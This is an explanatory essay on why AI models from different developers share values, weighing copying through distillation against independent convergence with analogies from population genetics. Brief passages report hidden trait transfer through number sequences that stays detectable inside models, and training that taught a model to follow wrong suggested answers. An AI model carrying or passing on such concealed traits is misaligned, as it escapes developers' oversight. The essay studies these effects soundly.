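# Copying or convergence: how to tell why different AI models share values

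## What could make different AI models share values?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn to write by training on an enormous quantity of text. Rival companies build these assistants, yet the assistants resemble one another in more than ability. They tend to give similar answers to political questions, refuse similar requests and come across as much the same polite, rather careful helper. Occasionally one gives a competitor's name as its own.

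One explanation is copying. Developers train models partly on the output of other models, and the new models may pick up traits along with the skills the developers wanted. The other explanation is convergence, in which companies that never used each other's models produced models with similar values because they had the same kinds of customers, laws and training methods.

Here, a model's values are stable tendencies in what it endorses, what it refuses and how it presents itself. Researchers measure them from behaviour, and calling them values does not imply that the model feels or believes anything. A model's persona is the character it presents, including its name, manner and self-description.

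### How a model comes by its traits

Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next word of a text. After each batch of guesses, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that later guesses are a little better. The result is a base model, which does little except continue text. Given a question, it may well respond with a second question, as if continuing an exam paper.

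Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it example answers to imitate. They also have people or other models rate competing answers. They then reward answers that rate well or that pass an automatic check, such as matching the known solution to a maths problem. A value can come from the text used in pretraining or from the examples, ratings and rewards used in post-training.

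Training data can also come from another model. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is attractive because a good teacher can produce a hundred thousand worked solutions far more cheaply than people can. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways models learn from model output. Developers generate synthetic training text in bulk, refine a model on its own answers, or take a freely available base model and train it further on text from its assistant version. Web pages also contain more and more model-written text, so a developer who collects training data from the web may unintentionally train on a rival's output.

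Vo and colleagues use the term "lineage" for a chain of models in which each supplies the next one's training data. The term needs a slightly broader meaning to include copied weights, because many developers publish their models' weights and anyone can download them and train them further. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models on the public repository Hugging Face, traced family trees of this kind and found that traits often stay the same from parent to child. It tracked traits such as licence, language and task, so it is evidence about descent, not values.

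### Two ideas from evolutionary biology

Biologists have long had to distinguish similarities due to shared descent from similarities due to adaptation. They also know that a trait can spread without being useful, through a process called genetic hitchhiking. Genes that sit close together on a chromosome are usually inherited together. If a useful mutation appears near a variant that does nothing for its owner, the useless variant spreads with the mutation as the descendants of that chromosome multiply. *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome* (Charlesworth, 2008) traces the term to a 1967 paper by Kojima and Schaffer, but the standard treatment came from *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (Maynard Smith and Haigh, 1974), which worked out how large the effect should be.

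Recombination, the exchange of pieces between paired chromosomes, limits this effect because it can separate the useful mutation from the neutral site. The effect is therefore large only for sites close to the mutation. Let *s* be the advantage that the mutation gives, *c* the chance per generation that recombination separates it from the neutral site, and *N* the population size. Once the mutation has taken over, the neutral variant that was not on the chromosome where the mutation arose survives at roughly (*c*/*s*) × ln *N* of its original frequency, an approximation that holds while the result is small. For a population of a million and a 10% advantage, Maynard Smith and Haigh's exact calculation leaves that variant at 1.4% of its starting frequency when *c* is 1 in 10,000, 13% when *c* is 1 in 1,000, and 51% when *c* is 5 in 1,000.

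Copying between models also has something like *c*. A developer who copies a model's weights gets everything, much as a dividing bacterium passes on its whole genome. A developer who trains on a teacher's answers gets only what those answers convey, and can filter them first to try to separate the wanted skill from the unwanted trait, though filtering doesn't always work. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that doesn't mention the trait. Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls through ten generations of models using number sequences.

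Milk digestion is a real genetic example. Most people lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, during childhood, but many people of European descent keep it. *Genetic signatures of strong recent positive selection at the lactase gene* (2004) examined 101 genetic markers around the lactase gene. In northern European-derived populations, about 77% of chromosomes carried the same largely unbroken stretch of DNA, over a million letters long, which included the milk-digestion variant. Dairy farming favoured that variant, and the DNA around it spread with it. A long shared stretch does not prove this by itself. *World-wide distributions of lactase persistence alleles* (Liebert, López and colleagues, 2017) found another long stretch in the same region with none of the common milk-digestion variants, and attributed it to low recombination there.

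The same trait also illustrates convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar traits under similar pressures. *Convergent adaptation of human lactase persistence in Africa and Europe* (2007) studied 470 Tanzanians, Kenyans and Sudanese and identified three variants associated with adult milk digestion. None was the European variant, and each had arisen on its own background of neighbouring DNA, so these populations had not got the trait from Europe. They kept animals and drank milk, and natural selection produced the same trait through different mutations. Liebert and colleagues put the number of independent variants worldwide at five or more.

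### Copied or separate, favoured or not

Copying and convergence differ in two ways, so they are not two ends of one scale. The first is history, or whether the trait passed from model to model or arose separately. The second is cause, or whether anything favoured the trait for its own sake.

Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, uses the heart to explain the point about cause. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Natural selection spread both traits, but only the pumping helped animals survive, so there was selection *of* the noise and selection *for* the pumping. Sober holds that there is selection for a trait if and only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. He was responding to Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini, who had argued that when two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot favour one and not the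 other. Sober replies that experimenters can separate the traits. They could muffle the heart while letting it pump, then stop the pumping while keeping the noise, and see which change harms the animal.

For a language model, the nearest thing to reproductive success is being favoured in training and business decisions, as when a rater scores an answer higher, a developer keeps a behaviour in the next version, or a customer renews. One could test whether these decisions favoured a trait by comparing the model with a version that lacks the trait but is otherwise the same. If raters and customers respond to both versions in the same way, selection was not favouring the trait. Developers could run that experiment on most traits. Outsiders can try it only on models whose weights are public, and even then they do not see the sales figures.

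Crossing the two points gives four combinations, here with a hypothetical example of each.

| | Favoured for its own sake | Not favoured for its own sake |
|---|---|---|
| **Copied from another model** | *Imitation.* A developer likes the way a rival's model declines risky medical questions, and trains on those refusals. | *Hitchhiking.* A developer trains on a rival's maths solutions to gain the skill, and the student takes on the rival's political lean as well. |
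| **Arose separately** | *Convergent selection.* Two developers with no data in common each train their model to refuse bomb-making instructions, because customers and the law demand it. | *Shared source or common regularity.* Two developers train on much the same web text, and both models absorb the moral outlook most common in it. |

Imitation combines copying with selection, a possibility people forget when they treat copying and convergence as alternatives. The Fula people of West Africa provide a genetic parallel. *kalis*, a paper on genetics software, describes an earlier comparison that found Fula DNA around the lactase gene to be unusually close to Eurasian DNA. The researchers concluded that the European milk-digestion variant had entered the Fula population and that selection had then made it common, within the past two thousand years. Biologists use the term "convergent evolution"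 loosely. Fraser and Whiting (2019), in *What can be learned by scanning the genome for molecular convergence*, apply it to this route too, because each population is adapting independently to its surroundings. Convergent selection among models is a narrower idea that excludes anything one model took from another.

The bottom right corner of the table includes both shared sources and regularities that any competent learner would pick up from almost any text. A shared source is human-written text, or a set of rating norms, that several developers use. It makes their models alike even though no model copied another and nobody wanted the trait. Regularities also make models alike, so if two models both place Paris in France, their agreement is not evidence of contact. Comparisons of models therefore need a null baseline, which is the similarity we would expect if the explanation being tested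 were false. The most useful evidence of copying is a neutral marker, an arbitrary feature such as a pet phrase that no pressure favours and that two developers would be unlikely to arrive at independently.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe another way models could come to share values, which they confusingly also call hitchhiking. Rewarding a model makes its highly rewarded outputs more likely, along with whatever else those outputs have in common. For a trait that can be read off the output, they show that the average level changes in one training step by Cov(*ω*, *s*), where *s* is the amount of the trait in an output and *ω* is the factor by which the step multiplied that output's probability. This is a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes between generations. In a toy simulation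 with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait that played no part in the reward still rose when it correlated positively with answer quality, and fell when the correlation was negative. Two developers who reward the same thing could therefore get the same by-product without anything passing between their models.

Their experiment on a language model is a less clear case. They trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic, put a suggested answer in each prompt and rewarded only correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. But the questions had four options, so a model that was poor at arithmetic would have earned more reward by following these suggestions than by guessing. By Sober's criterion, that looks like selection *for* deference, even though nobody had asked for it. A trait belongs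 in the right-hand column only if nothing favoured it, not merely if nobody intended it.

A mix of shared origins and similar pressures is also likely. Fraser and Whiting describe populations that adapt separately by drawing on variants they all inherited from a common ancestor. Similarly, every base model might pick up a leaning from web text, which each developer's raters then strengthen. The resulting likeness would come partly from the shared text and partly from the raters' pressure, so it makes sense to ask how much each contributes.

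### What counts as a pressure

"Market and training pressures" covers several forces that act at different times. During training, if raters are told to prefer a courteous refusal to a blunt one, the model becomes more courteous. Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, have much the same effect, since a developer who wants a good score on a safety test will train for one. Buyers exert pressure later. A bank that puts an assistant in front of its customers does not want it to insult them or tell them how to vote, and the bank can switch to another supplier. Regulators can fine a company or keep its product off the market, and because their demands differ from country to country, they can make models less alike as well as more alike. Reputational risk probably gives every developer a reason to err toward caution, since an offensive answer can end up in the newspapers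 and a needlessly timid one seldom does.

Raters can also be a shared source. They create pressure for courtesy when they score answers higher for being courteous, but the people who write the example answers are only a source when the model picks up phrases they happen to favour.

### Why the answer matters

A developer or a government may want to change a value that many models share. If the value was only carried along, a developer can train it out at little commercial cost, because no customer chose the product for it and no test score depends on it. The technical work may still be awkward. Some of the student models that Vo and colleagues trained stopped mentioning owls once the experimenters removed the default instructions, but the trait was still detectable in measurements inside the models. There is also no reason to expect a carried trait to go away by itself, since nothing pushes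 against it.

If a developer removes a value that outside pressure favours, however, it loses ratings or sales or faces legal trouble, and the same raters and customers push the next version back toward that value. Maynard Smith and Haigh found a similar contrast in genes. After a selective sweep shifts the variant frequencies at a linked neutral site, no force restores them, but a site under its own selection tends to return to its earlier balance unless the sweep has eliminated one of the variants. Developers can always write new training examples, so they rarely lose a favoured trait for good.

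The history of a shared value also matters because it determines where a change would have to start. If models unintentionally inherited a political lean from one widely used teacher model, correcting or replacing that teacher would alter many later models at once. The same correction would do little about a refusal that developers had copied because they wanted it, since they would train it back in.

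## How alike are the models' values?

Most studies that compare models' values report that the values are very similar, and some scores are near the top of the scale. But these studies measure different things, and two models that look almost identical on one measure can be far apart on another. How much agreement to expect anyway also matters, since any two assistants that give sensible answers will agree on a lot.

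### Similarity that rises with capability

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put together 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two descriptions at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only the answer A or B. They repeated each question with the options swapped, because a model's choice can depend on which option comes first.

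From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers that outcome. Models do not always answer the same way twice, so the researchers treated the utility of an outcome *o* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ*(*o*) and variance *σ*²(*o*). This is called a Thurstonian model, and it gives the chance that the model picks *x* over *y*:

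P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If two outcomes have means one unit apart and both variances are 1, the model picks the one with the higher mean about 76% of the time. The researchers fit this formula by finding the means and variances that best reproduce the model's observed choices. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs, so their program asked only about the pairs likely to be most informative.

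The researchers compared the models' lists of utilities for the same outcomes by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and close to 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, including across different families of models. More capable models also gave lower rankings to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though a few capable models were exceptions. On a separate set of 150 American policy proposals, most models had similar political preferences.

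Mazeika and colleagues guess that overlapping pretraining data causes the convergence, but they did not test this. They order models by exam score, and the higher-scoring models have probably had more elaborate post-training as well as more text. Shared rating norms in post-training would therefore explain the trend about as well.

Noise could also explain part of why more capable models' preferences look more alike. Weak models give noisy answers, and noise makes any two lists of preferences look less similar. Mazeika and colleagues found that less capable models had weaker preferences and more often had circular ones, preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular. In psychologists' standard formula for the effect of noise, the observed correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product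 of the two measures' reliabilities. If two models' preferences truly correlate at 0.9, the observed correlation is 0.45 when half the variation in each list is noise, and about 0.86 when only 5% is. Similarity could therefore rise steeply with capability even if the underlying preferences were just as alike in the small models.

This explanation fits a result that seems to contradict the convergence finding. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 models and found that larger ones show more variability across values. The test covers the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (roughly, concern for everyone and for nature). It has 104 real questions from chatbot logs and advice forums, each with five possible answers. People rated how close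 each answer was to their own thoughts and filled in a standard values questionnaire. An answer counted as a measure of a value if its ratings correlated at 0.3 or more with people's questionnaire scores for that value. The models then rated the same answers.

Most models scored high on benevolence, security and self-direction, and low on power, achievement and tradition. Small models gave all ten values much the same score, while larger models rated some clearly higher than others. This greater variability is within each model's own profile, and doesn't mean that large models differ more from one another. If anything, their profiles can correlate more strongly, because a nearly flat profile has few highs and lows for another model's to match.

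### What a correlation of 0.99 can show

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest figures. The researchers collected 3,000 dilemmas from Reddit about work, money, study, relationships and everyday ethics. For each dilemma, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote actions that expressed each of Schwartz's ten values, and the researchers arranged these into 15,000 four-option questions. Five models from American developers and five from Chinese developers then chose what to do. The correlation between every pair of models was between 0.99 and 1.00.

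For each model, Huang and colleagues calculated how often it chose the benevolent option, how often it chose the option that expressed power, and so on, which gave ten frequencies per model. The correlation is between two models' lists of frequencies, not between their answers to individual dilemmas.

Models with the same averages can still disagree on many questions, or even all of them. Suppose one model always picks the benevolent option in questions about work and the security option in questions about family, and another does the reverse. If there are equally many questions of each kind, the two models have the same frequencies and correlate perfectly, yet they disagree on every question. Real models are surely much closer than that, but the 0.99 correlation doesn't measure how often they would give a user the same advice. The share of questions on which two models chose the same option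 would be much more useful here.

The options may also raise the correlation. An action written to express power may often be bad advice for somebody who has quarrelled with a sister. If every model avoids such actions for that reason, the ten frequencies will be similar across models even if the models share only basic competence.

Huang and colleagues also gave a sample of the questions to people born and living in the United States, and kept the 47 who passed the attention checks. Correlations between pairs of people ranged widely, from −0.79 to 0.98. Some of that range is probably noise, because each person answered only about 107 scenarios. If a person chose a value a tenth of the time, the sampling error in that frequency is roughly three percentage points, compared with about a quarter of a point for a model that answered all 15,000 questions. People also gave the same answer to a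 repeated question only 69% of the time.

The average of the 47 people, however, correlated at 0.99 with the average of the ten models. This is the study's most important number for deciding between copying and convergence, because the models' average is about as close to the average person as the models are to one another, and the people weren't trained on ChatGPT's answers. A model that had absorbed the most common opinions from human text could produce the same correlation. Huang and colleagues credit alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model helpful and harmless, but they did not compare the same model before and after that training, so their data can't show whether it is the cause.

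### Agreement about agreement

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about how models compare with people. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, a large international poll. Models from different developers clustered at the edge of the human range. Most models were further from the most similar country than any two countries were from each other.

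Part of the conflict comes from how the studies measure similarity. Correlation compares the shape of two profiles and ignores their size, so a model whose scores were all twice the average person's would still correlate perfectly with that person. Zhang and colleagues measured distance, which captures the difference. Huang and colleagues also noticed it, reporting that their models had the same priorities as people but more extreme scores.

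Even the tight cluster has outliers. Zhang and colleagues list how far each of 22 leading models lies from the human average, and most of the well-known commercial ones are between 0.9 and 1.15 away. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is at 1.505 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is at 0.536. Those two must be at least 0.97 apart, well above the average distance of 0.527 that the paper gives for people. Gemini 2.5 Pro also stood out when Huang and colleagues gave their ten models a conventional values questionnaire. Its average correlation with the others was 0.70, while every pair of the other models correlated above 0.85. On the Reddit dilemmas, however, it was practically indistinguishable from the rest.

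The surveys differ on which values the models share. Zhang and colleagues find that stimulation, the taste for novelty and excitement, ranks first for most of the commercial models. In Huang and colleagues' questionnaire, models showed little preference for stimulation and ranked self-direction, universalism and benevolence highest. Security is among the favourites in Han and colleagues' test but unremarkable in that questionnaire. In Huang and colleagues' study, the models' stated values also correlated at only 0.32 with their choices in the dilemmas. So although the finding that models resemble one another is fairly robust, any particular description of their common values depends heavily on how the researchers asked.

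Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuning made each model's own answers more consistent. It also moved the centre of those answers, in a direction that depended on the model family. Qwen models moved almost straight towards the human average, whereas early Llama models moved in a rather different direction. This counts against the idea that post-training pushes every model the same way. The models could still be moving towards the same point, though, because models that start in different places have to move in different directions to reach it. Comparing the distances between models before and after tuning would show whether it brought them closer together.

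Some differences remain even when models describe themselves freely. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and revise their own system prompts, the instructions a model reads before a conversation, starting from an empty one. In some of the 54 runs he gave them no goal, and in others he asked them to make themselves happier or to create a better version of themselves. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared as values in most of each model's runs. Four models also had a distinct emphasis: Claude Opus 4.5 stressed uncertainty, GPT-4o care and collaboration, GPT-5.1 craft and the user's autonomy, and Grok-4 playfulness and safety. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had none.

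To see how strong these signatures were, Stroganov calculated what share of the kinds of value named in two final prompts appeared in both. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. The difference is statistically significant but small, so a model's final prompts resembled each other only slightly more than they resembled another model's. The prompts also show only which values a model writes down, which may not affect its answers. In one of the runs that asked for a better version, GPT-4o rewrote its instructions about a hundred times. Stroganov had a blind judge check 20 of GPT-4o's changes from runs of that kind, and the judge could never reliably tell which version gave better answers.

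### Compared with what?

Whether 0.48 or 0.99 is high depends on the null baseline. A dispute about creative writing shows how much the choice of baseline can matter.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 70 models a hundred open-ended requests taken from real chatbot conversations, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. The researchers converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. The average score for a pair of different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers paired at random. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and some of their phrases matched word for word.

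But two answers picked at random usually respond to different requests. One might be a blurb for an invented religion and the other an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two writers, human or model, would beat this baseline if they stuck to the same topic. Beating it therefore shows only that the answers are relevant to the request.

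Schaeffer and colleagues therefore built a harder baseline from Jiang and colleagues' data. It used pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one that compares time to a river and one that compares it to a thief. They sorted the answers by idea in two ways, once with a clustering program and once by having a language model read them. The pairs with different ideas had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

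| Pairs of answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Different requests | median about 0.11 (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Same request, different ideas | median 0.70 to 0.72 (Schaeffer and colleagues) |
| Same request, different models | average 0.71 to 0.82, by pair of models (Jiang and colleagues) |
| Same request, same model | average above 0.8 in 79% of cases (Jiang and colleagues) |

So most of the difference between 0.11 and 0.8 comes from answering the same question. But Schaeffer and colleagues find that an effect remains. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61.2% of answer pairs exceeded 0.8, which is two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas (20% to 32%).

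That surviving effect is weaker evidence of likeness between models than it seems. The 61.2% comes from a chart of repetition within single models, so it is evidence that a model repeats itself. The chart's entries also appear to be shares of requests, sorted by average similarity, although the accompanying text calls them shares of response pairs. If so, the two percentages measure slightly different things. The second and third rows of the table give a better comparison for different models. The least similar models score about the same as answers that express different ideas, and the most similar score roughly 0.1 higher. This comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians and the sets of models and requests differ.

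The harder baseline may also be too strict. It consists entirely of model-written answers, so if all models share a style, the baseline has it too and the comparison can't detect it. Only human answers to the same requests would fix this. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them.

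The content of the answers is stronger evidence of likeness than the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues had asked models for a metaphor about time and described the answers as two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues counted the metaphors in responses from 43 of the original models and found a river in 90.2% of them and some form of weaving in 3.3%. In new answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river. That is a lot of agreement for a request with no right answer. Still, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The models might be narrower than human writers or might reflect them faithfully, and we can't tell which without the human answers.

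The current version of Jiang and colleagues' paper describes the randomly paired answers as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline. It does not settle why models from different companies sound alike, but suggests that shared data pipelines or contamination by model-written text may be the cause.

Research on values also has little data on how much people with different outlooks agree when given the same questions. If they agree much less than the models do, the models' high agreement would be surprising. The 47 people in Huang and colleagues' study are a start, but they come from one country, and the correlations between them reflect both real differences in outlook and noise from short questionnaires.

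### Alike without copying or selection

Models might also become alike because they all learn about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed this idea in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the pattern of internal activity that an input produces in a model. Under the hypothesis, models' representations converge on a shared statistical picture of reality as the models become more capable, even when one model learns from images and another from text.

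To test it, they gave photographs to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found its nearest neighbours in each model, which are the other items the model represents most similarly, and counted how many the two models shared. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. One proposed reason is that a model that must do many tasks well has fewer workable ways to represent the world. The overlap was modest, though, reaching only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

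This finding also had a baseline problem. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić, of the Swiss university EPFL, showed that common measures of similarity between representations rise with the size of the networks, even when there is no real correspondence. To correct for this, they shuffled the items, so that one model's representation of a dog might be compared with the other's representation of a bridge, and measured the similarity that arose by chance. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but the local agreement remained. Different models do tend to place the same items next to each other, but they don't seem to be converging on the same overall arrangement.

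Mazeika and colleagues draw on this line of work when they suggest that models' evaluations may converge in the same way as their descriptions of the world. But models with similar descriptions can still evaluate things differently. For example, two models can represent a request for bomb-making instructions in much the same way, and one can refuse it while the other complies. Facts about the world also constrain what counts as a good description, but it is much less clear that they determine how a model should weigh tradition against self-direction.

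In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Zeyu Michael Li and colleagues (2025) tested two possible causes of similarity. They separately varied how much training data two models shared and how much their training tasks overlapped, in systems ranging from small image classifiers to language models. Each kind of overlap made the models' representations more alike, and the two together had the largest effect. This gives some support to the guess about pretraining data, at least for representations. But rival developers also train their models for the same job of helpful assistant, and the experiment suggests that this would make the models more alike even if they shared no training data.

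## What evidence would tell copying from independent convergence?

Even with a good baseline, a similarity score measures only how alike two models are, not how they became alike. Population geneticists have the same difficulty. If several populations of a plant all tolerate poisoned soil, the tolerance looks much the same whether it arose once and spread or arose several times independently. Geneticists therefore pay less attention to the tolerance itself and more to the surrounding genetic variants that give the plant no advantage.

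### How geneticists trace a shared adaptation

*Distinguishing among modes of convergent adaptation using population genomic data* (Lee and Coop, 2017) considers three ways populations can end up with the same genetic adaptation. The mutation may have happened separately in each population. It may have happened once and spread to the others through migration. Or it may already have been a rare variant in the populations' common ancestor, which geneticists call standing variation, and selection later made it common in each descendant population.

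Lee and Coop first measure how related the populations are in general. At a neutral site, a variant's frequency drifts up and down by chance, and some of these changes are shared between populations that separated recently or still exchange migrants. For each pair of populations, the researchers calculate the covariance of the frequencies (how strongly they vary together) across many neutral sites, all too far from the gene of interest for its spread to have affected them. These covariances are the null baseline, the resemblance we would expect without selection.

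They then look at the neutral sites close to the selected gene. On every route, hitchhiking moves the frequencies of these neighbours much further than drift would have. The routes differ in whether the neighbours move in the same direction in different populations:

- After independent mutations, each population's mutation sits on a different chromosome with its own set of neighbours. A neighbour that rises in one population may fall in another, so the covariance stays at the baseline.
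- After migration, both populations have the same piece of chromosome. Its neighbours rise together, and the covariance goes well above the baseline over a fairly long stretch of DNA.
- With standing variation, recombination had many generations to shuffle the variant's surroundings before selection began. The covariance rises only very close to the gene. Fraser and Whiting describe how this looks when researchers plot the differences between populations: a dip at the shared variant with a peak on either side, where each population's sweep dragged along different neighbours.

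Finally, Lee and Coop calculate how probable the observed frequencies are under each route, and under a model without selection, and see which fits best. The strength of selection and the number of migrants are unknown, so they try many combinations of values. Tittes (2020), whose software package *rdmc* runs the method, asks for at least three populations with the adaptation and three without it.

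The scores combine evidence from many sites as if each site were independent, although neighbouring sites aren't, so they can rank the routes but make the ranking look more certain than it is. Lee and Coop also simulated data to check how well supported a ranking was. Tittes's package did not include that check when it came out.

Two cases of convergent evolution had different genetic sources. Two populations of yellow monkeyflower adapted to copper-contaminated soil using a variant that predated copper mining in the region. In killifish that tolerate industrial pollution, a single location in the genome had both independent mutations and a variant that had spread by migration. *Urban rendezvous along the seashore*, a review of evolution in ports, also uses killifish to show that all three sources of variation (existing variants, new mutations and migration) can occur in one system, often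 in combination.

The largest application covered here is to maize and its wild relative teosinte. *The population genetics of convergent adaptation in maize and teosinte* (Tittes, Lorant and colleagues, 2025) sampled five maize and six teosinte populations in Mexico and found 101 selective sweeps that two or more populations shared. The method assigned 50 of them to migration, 40 to standing variation and 1 to independent mutation. The other 10 fitted the neutral model best, so relatedness alone could account for them.

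Tittes and colleagues expected maize and teosinte growing side by side to share more adaptations than distant pairs, because they face the same conditions and can easily interbreed. But no pair shared more than chance would predict. The list of sweeps is uncertain, though. When the researchers repeated the search on a second sample of plants from one site, the two samples shared 67% of sweeps for maize and 80% for teosinte. Some shared sweeps may also date from before the populations separated.

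Other plants show similar proportions but also some of the method's weaknesses. *Repeated genetic adaptation under demographic limits in kiwifruit* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attributed nearly 90% of its candidate genes in two kiwifruit species to standing variation, 9.8% to migration and 2.4% to independent mutation. Those percentages match a list of 41 genes, so the 2.4% would be a single gene. In a separate search for DNA sites associated with climate, the two species shared 2,092 genes but only two individual sites. That fits a little poorly with both species reusing the same ancestral variants, although the sites may only be near the variants that matter. In *Parallel and nonparallel genomic responses contribute to herbicide resistance in Ipomoea purpurea*, a study of a common weed, migration and standing variation scored about equally well in the region with the strongest signal,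 so the method could not separate them there.

Tittes and colleagues give reasons for the low figure of 1 in 101 that are specific to their plants: the populations still exchange genes, they separated fairly recently, and even a very useful new mutation usually disappears by chance while it is rare. Independent origins are common elsewhere, as with milk digestion in people, so it would be a mistake to use the figure as a guess about language models.

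Ralph and Coop (2015), in *Convergent Evolution During Local Adaptation to Patchy Landscapes*, compare how quickly a patch of unusual habitat gains a useful genetic variant through new mutation and through migration from another patch. New mutations arrive faster if the patch is large and the mutation rate is high. Migrants arrive more slowly the further away the other patch is and the more the variant harms animals in between. Past a critical distance, separate patches will probably adapt independently. Rock pocket mice, for example, have evolved dark fur on different black lava flows through at least two distinct genetic changes.

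### From genes to models

The three routes have reasonably close counterparts in AI. Independent mutation corresponds to separate development under pressure from customers or the law, and migration corresponds to distillation or copying weights. Standing variation corresponds to a tendency that models learn from shared human text and that each developer's post-training then strengthens. Here too, which route supplies a trait first depends partly on how easily the trait arises from scratch. A refusal to help with bombs is easy to produce, so a developer under pressure probably won't need a rival's model to get it, but an odd turn of phrase might never arise independently in two models.

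But all three of Lee and Coop's routes assume that selection favoured the trait. A value that hitchhiked was useless itself and spread only because it was linked to a trait that selection favoured. So their method can help trace a value's history, but we need separate evidence for its cause.

The copper-tolerant monkeyflowers show how hard it can be to identify the cause. Plants from a mine population carry a gene variant that kills some of their hybrid offspring when they cross with plants from elsewhere. The variant is near the copper-tolerance gene, and *Indirect Evolution of Hybrid Lethality Due to Linkage with Selected Locus* concludes that it became common by hitchhiking. If so, the signs of selection should be strongest next to the tolerance gene, but they were strongest next to the hybrid-lethality gene. The researchers still favour hitchhiking, but they could not completely rule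 out selection on the lethal variant itself.

To adapt the method to language models, researchers would first need a baseline for how closely two models are related. They could collect a few hundred arbitrary features unrelated to the value in question, such as the names a model gives to characters in stories, the prime number it usually picks as an example or how it uses headings. How often two models match on these features is a rough measure of how much training history they share. Researchers would then compare arbitrary details that come with the value. For refusals, these might include the wording of the apology and any strange exceptions, such as refusing to discuss fireworks but not flares. If two models match on these details far more often than on the unrelated features, their refusals probably have a common origin.

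This has two practical problems. A genome has a physical order, so geneticists know which neutral sites are close to the selected one, whereas "close" for a model can only mean that the same training examples would convey both features. Models that lack the value are also hard to find. Nearly every commercial assistant refuses to help build a bomb, so researchers would have to use base models or assistants retrained to refuse nothing, which differ from ordinary assistants in many other ways.

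### Why useless features make the best evidence

The idea that useless similarities are more informative about ancestry goes back to Darwin. Dolphins and sharks both have streamlined bodies, but water favours that shape in any fast swimmer, so it is poor evidence that they are close relatives. The tailbones that humans and monkeys share are better evidence, because humans have no use for a tail. Sober's *Common Ancestry* (2024) examines Darwin's view that adaptive similarities are weak evidence of shared descent and that neutral or harmful ones are stronger. An earlier essay, the National Humanities Center's *Common Ancestry and Natural Selection in Darwin's Origin* (2010), describes a world full of useless and harmful similarities as an "epistemological paradise" for anyone trying to establish common ancestry.

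School examiners use the same reasoning. If two pupils both answer a question correctly, they have probably both done the reading, but if they both give the same bizarre wrong answer, one has probably copied from the other.

The rule has exceptions in both directions, as a reply to comments on that essay acknowledges (National Humanities Center, 2010). A useful feature can be good evidence of copying if there were many equally good ways to get the benefit. All developers may want a polite refusal, for instance, but there are thousands of ways to phrase one. A useless feature can be poor evidence if it was already common. If two assistants both overuse the word "crucial", they may just have been trained on a lot of the same business writing. In *Modus Darwin reconsidered*, Helgeson (2016) goes further and argues that inferring common ancestry from similarity has serious limitations in general,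 and that Darwin did not reason that way. For models, we should at least say which kind of similarity we mean and how often it would occur without copying.

Shared mistakes look like a good source of neutral markers, since no customer pays for wrong answers. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of the 3,000 questions. If their mistakes had been unrelated and spread evenly over the questions, each model would have had to get about 49% wrong to produce that many four-way matches, which is close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

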